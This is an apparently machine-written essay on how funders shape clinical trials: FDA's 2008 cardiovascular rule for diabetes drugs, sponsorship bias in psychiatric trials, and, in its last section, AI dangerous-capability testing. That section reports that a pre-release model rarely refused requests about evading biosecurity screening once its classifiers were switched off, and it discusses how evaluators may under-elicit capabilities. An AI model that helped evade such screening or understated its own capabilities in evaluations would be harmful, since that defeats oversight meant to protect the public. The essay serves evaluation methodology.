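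The best later analysis did not settle whether rosiglitazone increases the risk of heart attacks. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained individual patient records from 33 trials. Rosiglitazone raised the odds of heart failure by 54%, with an interval from 14% to 109%. The estimate for heart attacks was a 17% increase in the odds, with an interval from an 8% decrease to a 51% increase. They also compared the patient records with GSK's published summaries for 29 trials, and found more heart attacks in the records for 26 of them.

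### The rule of 2008

FDA had other reasons for concern besides rosiglitazone. In the trials of muraglitazar, a related drug, 1.5% of patients taking it died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.7% of the other patients. In ACCORD, a trial of how far doctors should lower blood sugar, 257 patients died with intensive treatment and 203 with standard treatment. Lower blood sugar was therefore not reliable evidence that patients would live longer.

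In its 2008 guidance *Diabetes Mellitus*, the FDA asked companies to estimate how much a new drug changed the risk of major cardiovascular events, chiefly cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. The agency's next step depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio.

- If it was 1.8 or more, the company needed more data before applying for approval.
- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a further trial to bring the limit below 1.3.
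- If it was below 1.3, the company generally did not need another trial.

FDA also wanted an independent committee to judge cardiovascular events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. It wanted the trials to include elderly patients and those with advanced disease or poor kidney function. The guidance was not binding, but companies were legally required to run any trial that FDA ordered after approval.

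The limits determine how many events a company needs. Suppose it assigns equal numbers of patients to the drug and to placebo, and d patients in total have a major event. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√d, so the upper confidence limit lies 1.96 × 2/√d above the estimate. If the drug is harmless, the estimate will be less than 1.28 × 2/√d above zero in 90% of trials. To have a 90% chance of passing, the company therefore needs (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d to equal the logarithm of the margin, which gives:

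d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

| Upper limit | Events needed | Highest estimate that passes | Patient-years if 1% have an event each year | Patient-years if 3% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 12,200 | 4,100 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 61,100 | 20,400 |

In a heart safety trial, the company has to record enough heart events, such as heart attacks, rather than enroll a set number of patients. Frail patients had been a nuisance in blood sugar trials, but they had three times as many heart events, so enrolling them cut the cost of a heart trial to a third.

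Because companies now had to rule out harm, a company that believed its drug was safe had reason to pay for a larger trial with more statistical power. Under the 1.3 limit, a harmless drug has about a 30% chance of passing in a trial with 122 events and a 90% chance in one with 611.

Moderately harmful drugs could still pass under the rule. A drug that raised the risk by 30% would have about a 44% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit in a trial with 122 events, and could then be on sale for years before the next trial ended. A drug that raised the risk by 15% would meet even the 1.3 limit about a third of the time in a trial with 611 events.

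### What the companies' trials found

Companies responded by running *cardiovascular outcome trials*, which count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The table shows six of them, as their investigators reported them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2013 and 2016. In each trial, patients took either the drug or a placebo in addition to their usual care.

| Trial and drug | Patients | Patients with a major event | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
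|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53, saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| EXAMINE, alogliptin | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 (upper limit 1.16) |
| TECOS, sitagliptin | 14,671 | 1,690 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME, empagliflozin | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| LEADER, liraglutide | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
| SUSTAIN-6, semaglutide | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |

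All six drugs met the 1.3 limit. Three also reduced major cardiovascular events, which few people had expected. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, 5.7% of patients on empagliflozin died of any cause over about three years, compared with 8.3% on placebo. In LEADER, 8.2% of patients on liraglutide and 9.6% on placebo died over nearly four years. Doctors could not have learned this from trials of blood sugar, in which the drugs would mainly have differed by a fraction of a percentage point.

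SAVOR-TIMI 53 also found that saxagliptin increased hospitalizations for heart failure. Over about two years, 3.5% of patients on the drug were hospitalized for it, compared with 2.8% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.27, 1.07 to 1.51), or about 7 extra patients per 1,000. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, some experts were reassured that EXAMINE had not replicated this finding, while critics replied that the two trials differed too much to settle the matter. TECOS later found no such increase with sitagliptin, a drug of the same class. Heart failure was one of many secondary outcomes in SAVOR-TIMI 53, so chance could have played a part. The FDA nevertheless added a warning to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin in 2016.

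The safety test that saxagliptin passed did not count heart failure. The trial revealed the problem only because it was so large and its staff also recorded heart failure. Rosiglitazone itself would have met the 1.3 limit on RECORD's figures, since the upper confidence limit for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke was 1.15 in the original analysis and 1.17 in the re-examination. That combined measure also excluded heart failure, rosiglitazone's best-established harm.

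### Did the rule make the trials more informative?

The trials changed greatly, both in the number of events they recorded and in the patients they enrolled. Nissen and Wolski had found 158 heart attacks in 42 rosiglitazone trials, while SAVOR-TIMI 53 alone recorded more than 1,200 patients with a major event. FDA (2018), in a paper for its advisers, reported that only 3% to 13% of patients in saxagliptin's phase 3 trials had a history of coronary artery disease. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, nearly 80% had established cardiovascular disease. Liraglutide's early trials had excluded people with significant heart disease, but most of the patients in LEADER had it.

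Some companies also planned their trials around the number of events needed to test whether a drug met FDA's limits. SUSTAIN-6 was to run until at least 122 patients had had an event and everyone had been followed for two years, and the planners of TECOS aimed for about 611 events. Although the companies designed these trials, FDA effectively decided how informative they would be.

No companies were exempt from the rule, so there was no comparison group, and other changes may have contributed. Congress had strengthened FDA's power to order safety studies in 2007, and the rofecoxib scandal had made heart risks harder to ignore. Some large trials also came before the rule. Europe's regulator had asked for the RECORD trial, and researchers had tested pioglitazone in 5,238 high-risk patients in the PROactive trial. But greater caution in general would not explain why companies aimed for 122 or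 611 events.

Companies ran these trials repeatedly once their drugs' future depended on it, which undermines the defence that such trials are impractical. Their compliance does not show that they had previously wanted to hide harm, because a company that only wanted to save money would also have skipped the trials until it had to run them. At Adusumilli and Vemulapati's median of $41,000 per participant, SAVOR-TIMI 53 would have cost about $676 million, though a large, simple trial may cost less per person.

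Companies also wanted to run outcome trials when they expected good results. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that FDA approved new uses for empagliflozin and liraglutide based on their outcome trials, which let the makers advertise a heart benefit. AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* describes how makers of similar drugs launched separate heart failure trials after empagliflozin's success. The 2008 rule did not require those trials, but it had forced companies to collect information that some of them then found profitable.

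### Criticisms

The most obvious complaint about the rule is its cost. FDA applied it to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not earlier studies had shown any sign of heart trouble. If a company spent money showing that another drug of a familiar class was harmless, it could not spend that money testing something new. The rule might also have driven companies away from diabetes altogether, though FDA approved 13 new non-insulin diabetes drugs in the decade after it took effect.

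Choosing high-risk patients saved money but, like other forms of prognostic enrichment, made the results harder to apply to ordinary patients. For example, a trial in people whose arteries are already diseased might not reveal that a drug slowly harms healthy arteries.

Short follow-up is a related problem. SAVOR-TIMI 53 and SUSTAIN-6 followed patients for a median of 2.1 years, but people often take diabetes drugs for decades. A company that recruits sicker patients reaches the required number of cardiovascular events sooner, so it can satisfy the rule without learning much about the effects of long-term use.

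Doctors could adjust patients' other diabetes drugs in both the drug and placebo groups, and the FDA acknowledged that the comparator was "not a true placebo". Leaving people with uncontrolled blood sugar for years would be unethical, and *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* explains that researchers wanted similar blood sugar in both groups so that any difference in heart attacks would come from the drug itself. But patients on placebo may then have taken more of other drugs, which could have affected their hearts too. The trials also don't help much in choosing between two new drugs, because none of the six compared them directly.

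*Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* reports that the trials had enough statistical power to detect changes in major cardiovascular events combined, but often not in each kind separately. A drug could therefore increase strokes while reducing heart attacks, and the combined total might look reassuring.

### The plan to replace the rule

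By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the rule, and none had shown an excess of major cardiovascular events. The FDA asked its advisers whether to keep the rule. They voted to continue the trials but improve them, according to *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*.

Eight clean results are limited evidence that new diabetes drugs are safe for the heart. Even if the eight drugs were a random sample of such drugs and each trial gave the right answer, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful drugs would be 31% (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The eight drugs also came from only a few classes, so the results are weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way. The rule may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs, which would partly explain the clean results.

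In March 2020 FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and issued a draft to replace it, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The agency argued that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks or similar events, and that it should base demands for later trials on warning signs in a drug's own data. Companies would no longer have to rule out a particular increase in risk for every drug. They would instead have to test it in enough people:

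- at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in phase 3 trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for at least a year and 500 for at least two years
- at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease, although one patient can count in several groups

This is far more than the general guideline for long-term drugs, which calls for 1,500 patients in total and 100 for a year, and it still includes sicker patients. But it provides much less information about heart risk than the old rule. Suppose 1.5% of patients have a major event each year and the control group is as large as the drug group. The trials would record about 120 events, which is roughly the number a company needed to meet the old limit of 1.8 but only a fifth of the number it needed to meet the limit of 1.3. A drug that raised the risk by 30% would have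 about a 70% chance of showing no statistically significant increase.

FDA can still order a larger trial if it sees a warning sign, but a programme of this size will often be too small to reveal one. For moderate heart risks, the draft therefore puts much of the burden of proof back on the regulator and again gives companies a reason not to look further. In May 2026, more than six years after FDA withdrew the 2008 rule, its website still listed the replacement as a draft.

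## Do the results change when someone else funds or designs the trial?

If companies shape trials to suit their products, a drug should look worse when someone else pays for the trial. We can't tell from the Cochrane review's gap between company-funded and other trials whether this happens, because companies and universities often test different drugs against different competing drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) instead compares trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders.

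### The same two drugs under different funders

Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and, over the next decade and a half, funded trials comparing it with Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-selling antidepressant. Effexor was more effective in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three that had other funding. All 17 trials were double-blind and used the same standard outcomes. If funding made no difference, a split this favourable to Wyeth would still occur by chance about one time in eight, so this example is weak evidence by itself.

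Oostrom therefore made the same comparison for many pairs of drugs at once, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She treated placebo as one of the drugs, and counted a drug as sponsored if its maker had funded the trial, employed one of the authors or had other financial ties to them. The table shows three of her pairs. Each figure is the first drug's lead over the second, in percentage points, in the share of patients whose depression score at least halved. The number of trial arms is in brackets.

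| Comparison | First drug's maker involved | Maker not involved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine against placebo | 16 (29) | 2 (1) | 14 |
| Amitriptyline against fluoxetine | 9 (3) | −2 (10) | 11 |
| Sertraline against fluoxetine | 5 (4) | 21 (1) | −16 |

Individual pairs are unreliable, since many have only one trial on one side. But the difference favoured the maker's drug in 31 of 42 comparisons.

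To combine depression and schizophrenia trials, which use different scales, Oostrom converted the results to standard deviations. A drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved (95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27). That is about half the average lead over the weakest treatment in the comparison, which was 0.35. A drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial when its maker was involved, and the average chance of being the best was 39%.

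The effect was larger among pairs tested only in industry-funded trials (0.25) than among pairs also tested without industry funding (0.16). That makes sense if each company favours its own drug, as in the antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues studied. The effect was only 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which could be due to chance.

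*The effect of study sponsorship on a systematically evaluated body of evidence* (2010) found a smaller gap in 20 head-to-head trials of one class of antidepressants. Patients were 1.07 times as likely to respond to a drug when its maker funded the trial (1.02 to 1.11). If 60% responded without the maker's funding, about 64% would respond with it. According to the paper, this difference is unlikely to matter clinically.

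Like comparisons within a meta-analysis, Oostrom's method doesn't capture any advantage a sponsor gains by choosing a weaker comparator. The 0.17 therefore measures only how much the result of the same comparison changes with the funder.

### Trials that never reach a journal

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to publication bias, the tendency for trials with good results to be published more often. She had data on 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored drugs, an arm whose lead was one standard deviation larger was about 15 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal. Among unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

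Adding the 77 trials to the analysis reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. But many other trials are missing altogether. Oostrom looked up 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and found results for only 23% of them in her data. That suggests about four trials took place for every one she could see. She used this ratio in two rough calculations:

- If each known unpublished trial stands for four, the effect falls by about 50%.
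- If the whole sample should be four times as large, and all the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%.

The second calculation fills three-quarters of the enlarged sample with copies of the same 77 trials. Drugs tended to do worse in those trials when their makers were involved, so copying them shrinks the effect. If those drugs did better in the trials nobody has seen, publication bias explains less of the effect. The ratio of four comes from only a few recent years, and some of the registered trials may never have finished. Oostrom acknowledges that the estimates rest on strong assumptions and have large standard errors.

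More direct evidence comes from the FDA, which receives the results of all of a company's phase 2 and 3 trials when the company applies for approval. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the results published in journals. The table shows the drugs' benefit over placebo, measured in standard deviations between patients. Oostrom's figures use the spread between trial arms, so the two sets are not comparable.

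| | 12 drugs approved 1987–2002 | 4 drugs approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Benefit according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Benefit according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Unsuccessful trials reported as such | 11% | 47% |

Journals therefore exaggerated the older drugs' benefit by about a third and the newer drugs' by about a fifth. The trials' designs cannot explain this, because the journal and FDA figures come from the same set of trials. The exaggeration varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the benefit in the FDA's data was 10% lower than in journals for fluoxetine and 41% lower for nefazodone.

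Some of the unsuccessful trials were never published, including five of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs. Others were published in a way that made the results look better. Two trials of desvenlafaxine had each failed on the outcome the FDA used, but the company's researchers published them only as a combined analysis, which handled dropouts differently and showed a significant benefit. The article gave the separate results several pages in and left them out of the abstract.

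When Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared. They point out that the FDA approves the doses that succeeded, so this analysis drops many of the failures that companies had a reason to hide.

### After journals required registration

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to publish trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial or change its main outcome. If selective publication causes much of the sponsorship effect, the effect should have shrunk since then.

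Oostrom estimates that the effect of sponsorship fell from 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was about zero in registered trials and 0.19 in the others, but that difference is less certain because only 12% of the trial arms came from registered trials.

Other changes accompanied registration. In 2007 Congress required companies to report many trials' results publicly, and lawsuits had made hiding results riskier. Turner and colleagues also found that failures were reported more honestly in the newer drugs' trials, but they could not separate the effect of the rules from that of the scandals that led to them. Even if sponsorship had no effect within drug pairs, companies could still be choosing convenient questions.

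### Can the trials' design explain the rest?

Oostrom also tested whether makers ran their trials in ways that helped their own drugs. She estimated how each drug's results varied with seven features: the trial's size and length, the dose, the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, and how many dropped out. She then calculated that differences in these features would make a drug do 0.006 standard deviations better in its maker's trials, or 4% of the sponsorship effect.

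The 95% interval runs from −38% to 45%, so these features could explain nearly half the effect or could, on balance, have worked against the sponsor's drug. Oostrom could not observe other features that might matter, such as whether patients had other illnesses, how reliably they took their pills and how closely staff monitored them.

Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues (2012), in *Sponsorship, Antidepressant Dose, and Outcome in Major Depressive Disorder*, found a clearer sign of strategic design. They examined 58 trials in which an antidepressant's maker tested it against a competitor's. For each drug, they calculated where the average final dose fell within the usual range. In one trial, patients on bupropion took an average of 316 milligrams, above the usual maximum of 300, while those on the rival drug, escitalopram, averaged only 13 milligrams, in the lower half of its usual range of 10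 to 20.

Sinyor and colleagues sorted the antidepressant doses into bands such as low, intermediate and high. The sponsor's drug was in a higher band in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), and the rival was in a higher band in 3 (5%). An earlier study of arthritis painkillers found a similar imbalance, 48% against 4%. For the antidepressants, the imbalance was smaller under the dose ranges that regulators approved, at 35% against 15%.

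Unequal doses seem to have affected some results. Where the sponsor's drug had the higher dose, 49% of patients on it reached remission, compared with 43% on the rival. In the other trials, the figures were 47% and 45%. But in the bupropion trial, bupropion had the higher dose and 43% of patients on it reached remission, compared with 45% on escitalopram.

Higher dosing may explain roughly half of the sponsor's advantage in remission. Across all the trials, the odds of remission were 1.13 times as high on the sponsor's drug as on the comparison drug, but only 1.06 times as high in trials where the sponsor's drug was not given at a higher dose. The estimate of half assumes that dosing caused the whole difference between these two ratios. For response, a less demanding outcome, the odds ratios were 1.12 and 1.10, so on the same assumption dosing would explain only about a sixth of the advantage.

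The difference in doses may have innocent explanations. In most of the trials, doctors could raise the dose if the patient tolerated it, and they may have raised newer drugs further because these often have milder side effects. The best dose of a new drug may also be uncertain. But Sinyor and colleagues found that the protocols also allowed relatively higher maximum doses for the sponsor's drug, which doctors' decisions during the trial cannot explain. Every trial in their study had industry involvement, so they could not check whether independent researchers chose fairer doses.

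Oostrom could make that comparison, and found no clear difference in a drug's dose between trials its maker sponsored and trials it didn't. But she used the starting or minimum dose, and dose data were missing for 23% of trial arms. Her measure would treat two trials as the same if both started a drug at 50 milligrams, even if one let doctors go up to 200 and the other stopped at 100. The two studies are therefore compatible, because sponsors may gain from unequal dosing that Oostrom's data would largely miss.

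### Do companies simply test drugs that are likely to win?

Companies might get favorable results more often simply because they drop weak drugs before the large trials. Selective publication could produce the same pattern, so a fair comparison has to include trials that failed.

*Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared two complete sets of phase 3 cancer trials from 1980 to 2010. One set came from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which had to disclose its trials under a legal settlement, and the other came from a publicly funded Canadian research group. The new treatment was significantly better in 42% of GSK's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian group's. The trials' own investigators judged it superior in 80% and 44%, respectively.

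The gap may come from which questions each group chose to study, since hidden failures cannot explain it. Anti-nausea drugs made up 74% of GSK's comparisons but 17% of the Canadian group's. For those drugs, the average benefit was almost the same in both sets. The average effect on survival was also the same, although few GSK trials measured it. GSK's advantage also faded over the three decades.

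The most striking difference was in trials against placebo or no treatment. GSK's drug won all 11 of these comparisons, while the Canadian group's treatments won 3 of 10. This is consistent with GSK choosing effective drugs to test, since a good drug would do well against placebo whoever tested it. It is also consistent with GSK choosing comparators that its drugs were almost certain to beat. A company can predict a trial's result much more easily if it chooses both the drug and the comparator.

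Djulbegovic and colleagues consider such predictability an ethical problem. Their argument relies on *equipoise*, uncertainty about which treatment is better. If researchers know that the new drug will do better, they are giving the control group a worse treatment and learning little. Under equipoise, new treatments should do better about as often as they do worse, and in publicly funded trials between 25% and 50% succeed. In surveys that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, only 3% of people would join a trial if the new treatment had an 80% chance of being better.

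Fries and Krishnan argue that a high success rate reflects efficient research. A company that filters out bad drugs early exposes fewer patients to them in large trials. This is a good reason to test promising drugs, but a weaker reason to compare them with a treatment that doctors would not choose.

Oostrom's results suggest that industry tends to test more effective drugs, but that this doesn't fully explain the sponsorship effect, because the same drug against the same rival still did better when its maker was involved. Timing might explain a little of the remaining difference. Among trials comparing the same two drugs, those involving a drug's maker came about four years earlier on average, and a drug may win approval partly because its first trials happened to go well. Adjusting for the time since approval reduced the sponsorship effect from 0.17 to 0.14.

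### Two public trials that asked a different question

By the late 1990s, companies had run many trials comparing their newer antipsychotics with haloperidol, an older drug that often causes stiffness and tremor. In 2000 John Geddes and colleagues combined the results of 52 trials comparing newer antipsychotics with older ones. In trials where the haloperidol dose was 12 milligrams a day or less, the newer drugs were no more effective and no better tolerated overall, although they still caused fewer movement problems.

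The US National Institute of Mental Health then funded CATIE, a trial of 1,493 people with schizophrenia. Jeffrey Lieberman and colleagues published the results in 2005. The trial's designers chose perphenazine as the older drug because it was less likely than haloperidol to cause movement problems. Their endpoint was the time until a patient stopped the assigned drug for any reason. This reflected both benefit and side effects, since a patient might stop after starting to hear voices again or after gaining weight. The table shows how many stopped within 18 months.

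| Drug | Stopped | Average dose | Highest dose allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% | 20 mg | 30 mg |
| Risperidone | 74% | 3.9 mg | 6 mg |
| Perphenazine | 75% | 21 mg | 32 mg |
| Ziprasidone | 79% | 113 mg | 160 mg |
| Quetiapine | 82% | 543 mg | 800 mg |

The old drug, perphenazine, did about as well as three of the four newer ones. Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but its lead over perphenazine was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Patients on olanzapine also gained about 0.9 kilograms a month.

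Critics objected that CATIE's doses favoured olanzapine. Doctors could prescribe up to 30 milligrams of it, although the approved maximum was 20, and patients took 20 on average. The average dose of risperidone was just below the 4 to 8 milligrams at which earlier studies suggested it worked best. So public funding does not guarantee fair doses. Each company had also advised the institute on the dose of its own drug. Heres and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, but it gives each company a reason to ask for a generous dose range.

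Another problem was that some patients were already taking olanzapine when they joined. Those assigned to it could continue, while most others had to switch. Susan Essock and colleagues found in 2006 that patients who stayed on the same drug had an advantage, and that the differences between the drugs shrank once they removed these patients.

Britain's National Health Service funded a smaller trial, CUtLASS, in 227 people who needed a new antipsychotic because their old one had worked badly or caused side effects. They were randomly assigned to either an older or a newer type of drug, and their psychiatrists chose the specific drug. Peter Jones and colleagues, who reported the results in 2006, had expected the newer drugs to give patients a better quality of life after a year, but the results slightly favoured the older ones. Patients and doctors knew which drug was being used, though the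 assessors did not. About half of the older-drug group took sulpiride, which is less likely than haloperidol to cause movement problems, so the trial provides little evidence about haloperidol.

Neither trial shows that the companies' results were false. A newer drug can cause fewer movement problems than a high dose of haloperidol and still be no better overall than a moderate dose of perphenazine. CATIE changed the comparator, dose, endpoint and length of treatment at once, so nobody can tell how much each change mattered. Oostrom's method would not detect this kind of difference, because perphenazine is not among the drugs she studied.

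### How much is left for design?

When the same two drugs are compared, design probably explains less than half of the sponsor's advantage. If publication bias accounts for 50% to 90% of Oostrom's estimate of 0.17 standard deviations, the remaining 0.02 to 0.09 comes from a combination of design, lucky early trials, errors and chance. The reliability of this range depends on the assumptions about the missing trials.

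The choice of comparator is a further influence, but the size of its effect is harder to establish. When Oostrom compared trials of the same drug without holding the comparator fixed, the other treatment was on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective in the maker's trials. The sponsorship effect was still about 0.18 whether or not she held the set of drugs in the trial fixed, so weaker comparators did not visibly widen the average gap in these psychiatric trials. Oostrom cautions, however, that the looser comparison does not isolate the effect of sponsorship. Weaker comparators can still leave doctors without the comparison they need, as the trials before CATIE did.

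Separating these explanations would require a complete set of trials, published or not, with the full protocols and the range of doses allowed for both drugs. Trial registration since 2005 makes this more feasible, but companies would have to release the missing results, and independent researchers would have to test the same pairs of drugs. A more decisive experiment would take a group of drugs ready for phase 3, randomly assign either the maker or an independent team to design each trial, and make every result public. The drugs in the two groups would then be equally promising on average and no failures would be missing, so any consistent gap between the groups would have to come from how the trials were designed and run.

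## Which of these choices does an AI developer make when it tests for dangerous capabilities?

A *dangerous capability assessment* tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Developers usually run one before they release a model, and publish the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety. They compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. A model above a threshold needs stricter safeguards, such as *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

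An AI developer usually benefits from finding no dangerous capabilities, just as a drug company benefits from finding no side effects. The incentive is the opposite when a drug company tests for benefit. Finding a dangerous capability can delay a release and create a need for safeguards, which cost money and get in the way of honest users. A developer that cared only about its own profits would therefore test with too few people and make too little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

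### How the choices correspond

| Choice | In an AI test | Where the match with drug trials is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Internet search, an earlier model or human experts | The earlier model may itself be dangerous |
| Dose | Instructions, tools, computing budget and number of attempts | Users can raise the "dose" after release |
| Endpoint | Exam questions, written plans or laboratory work | Nobody can ethically test the real harm |
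| Patients | Novices or experts, using a model with or without safeguards | The developer chooses the version of the model as well as the people |
| Power | Number of participants and tasks, and the score that causes concern | One successful attacker may be enough for a disaster |

The closest equivalent of dose is *elicitation*, the effort to get the best performance a model can give. It can greatly change a score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models cope with unfamiliar environments, but 99% with different software connecting it to the test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but scores on a test that does could depend just as much on elicitation. The number of attempts also matters, because if a model succeeds one time in ten, a user who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success.

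The developer also decides which version of the model to test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testing Fable shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing the model with no safeguards shows what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the model.

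Testing several versions can reveal problems that a test of the finished product would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of OpenAI's latest flagship model. With full safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading biosecurity screening. But when OpenAI switched off the classifiers, an early version rarely refused, so the classifiers had provided almost all the protection. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

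### How many people an uplift study needs

An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Suppose 10% of people succeed with only the internet and 20% succeed with the model. With 25 people in each group, the study has about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 196 people in each group.

Whether a larger study benefits the developer depends on who bears the burden of proof. The table's first row gives the chance that this dangerous model passes if a model counts as safe until a study shows uplift. The second row gives the chance that a harmless model passes if a model counts as dangerous until a study rules out a 10-point increase.

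| | 25 per group | 196 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model passes because the study shows no uplift | 83% | 20% |
| Harmless model passes because the study rules out uplift | 22% | 91% |

As with diabetes drugs after 2008, the developer has a reason to pay for a large study only when it must rule out harm.

Even 196 people per group would be far too few to detect a small change in a low success rate. As with exemplin's heart attacks, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 successes per 1,000 people would take about 23,500 people per group. An increase that small could still matter if a single success killed many people.

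### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early uplift study of GPT-4. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students each answered five questions about stages in creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet, so each arm had 25 people. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

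GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and that of the students' answers by 0.25 points. It also made the answers somewhat more complete. None of the differences was statistically significant in OpenAI's analysis, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

OpenAI used a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons to limit false positives. It compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant. If it corrected for all 50 combinations, each result would have needed a p-value below 0.001. In the example of a model that doubles success from 10% to 20%, that threshold would cut the power of a study with 25 people per group from 17% to less than 2%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would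 have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that it guards against searching many outcomes for a lucky result, but this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more biologists reached a worrying score with GPT-4 than without it, which would happen only 1 time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. That argument is weaker, because the same 50 biologists did all five tasks. If the abler ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favour GPT-4. On the task that Marcus found most alarming, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the worrying score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large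 in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

Marcus was right about the main point, because in a study meant to give early warning, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI itself wrote that false negatives could do much more harm. A single test of total accuracy would have suited that purpose better, but choosing it after seeing the data would also be unreliable, so Marcus called for a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance. Walsh (2024) made the opposite objection, that even "mild uplift" may have been an overstatement because the study measured access to information and not the ability to make a weapon.

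Several of OpenAI's other choices made uplift harder to find. The participants used GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis tools, and the students used the standard version, which refused some requests. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists'. OpenAI also made uplift easier to find by giving the biologists a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, and by training the participants to use language models well.

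OpenAI said that it ruled out the tools for security reasons, and that it kept the study small because of cost, time and the danger of spreading harmful information. Each additional participant is one more person who has practised looking for such information. Drug trials face a similar ethical limit, because a larger trial to look for a side effect exposes more people to it.

These choices are documented, but the motives behind them are guesswork. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* quotes the news site Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers. Marcus guessed that the statistical error was not deliberate. The footnote supports his guess, since a company trying to hide an uplift would have had little reason to publish the fact that undermined its main conclusion.

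### Written answers and laboratory work

More recent studies show how much the endpoint matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did biology tasks on a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and often brought it close to or above that of human experts. Novices did better with AI on every benchmark except one, a set of long written tasks about virology.

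*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of novices in a real laboratory. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the process of building a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

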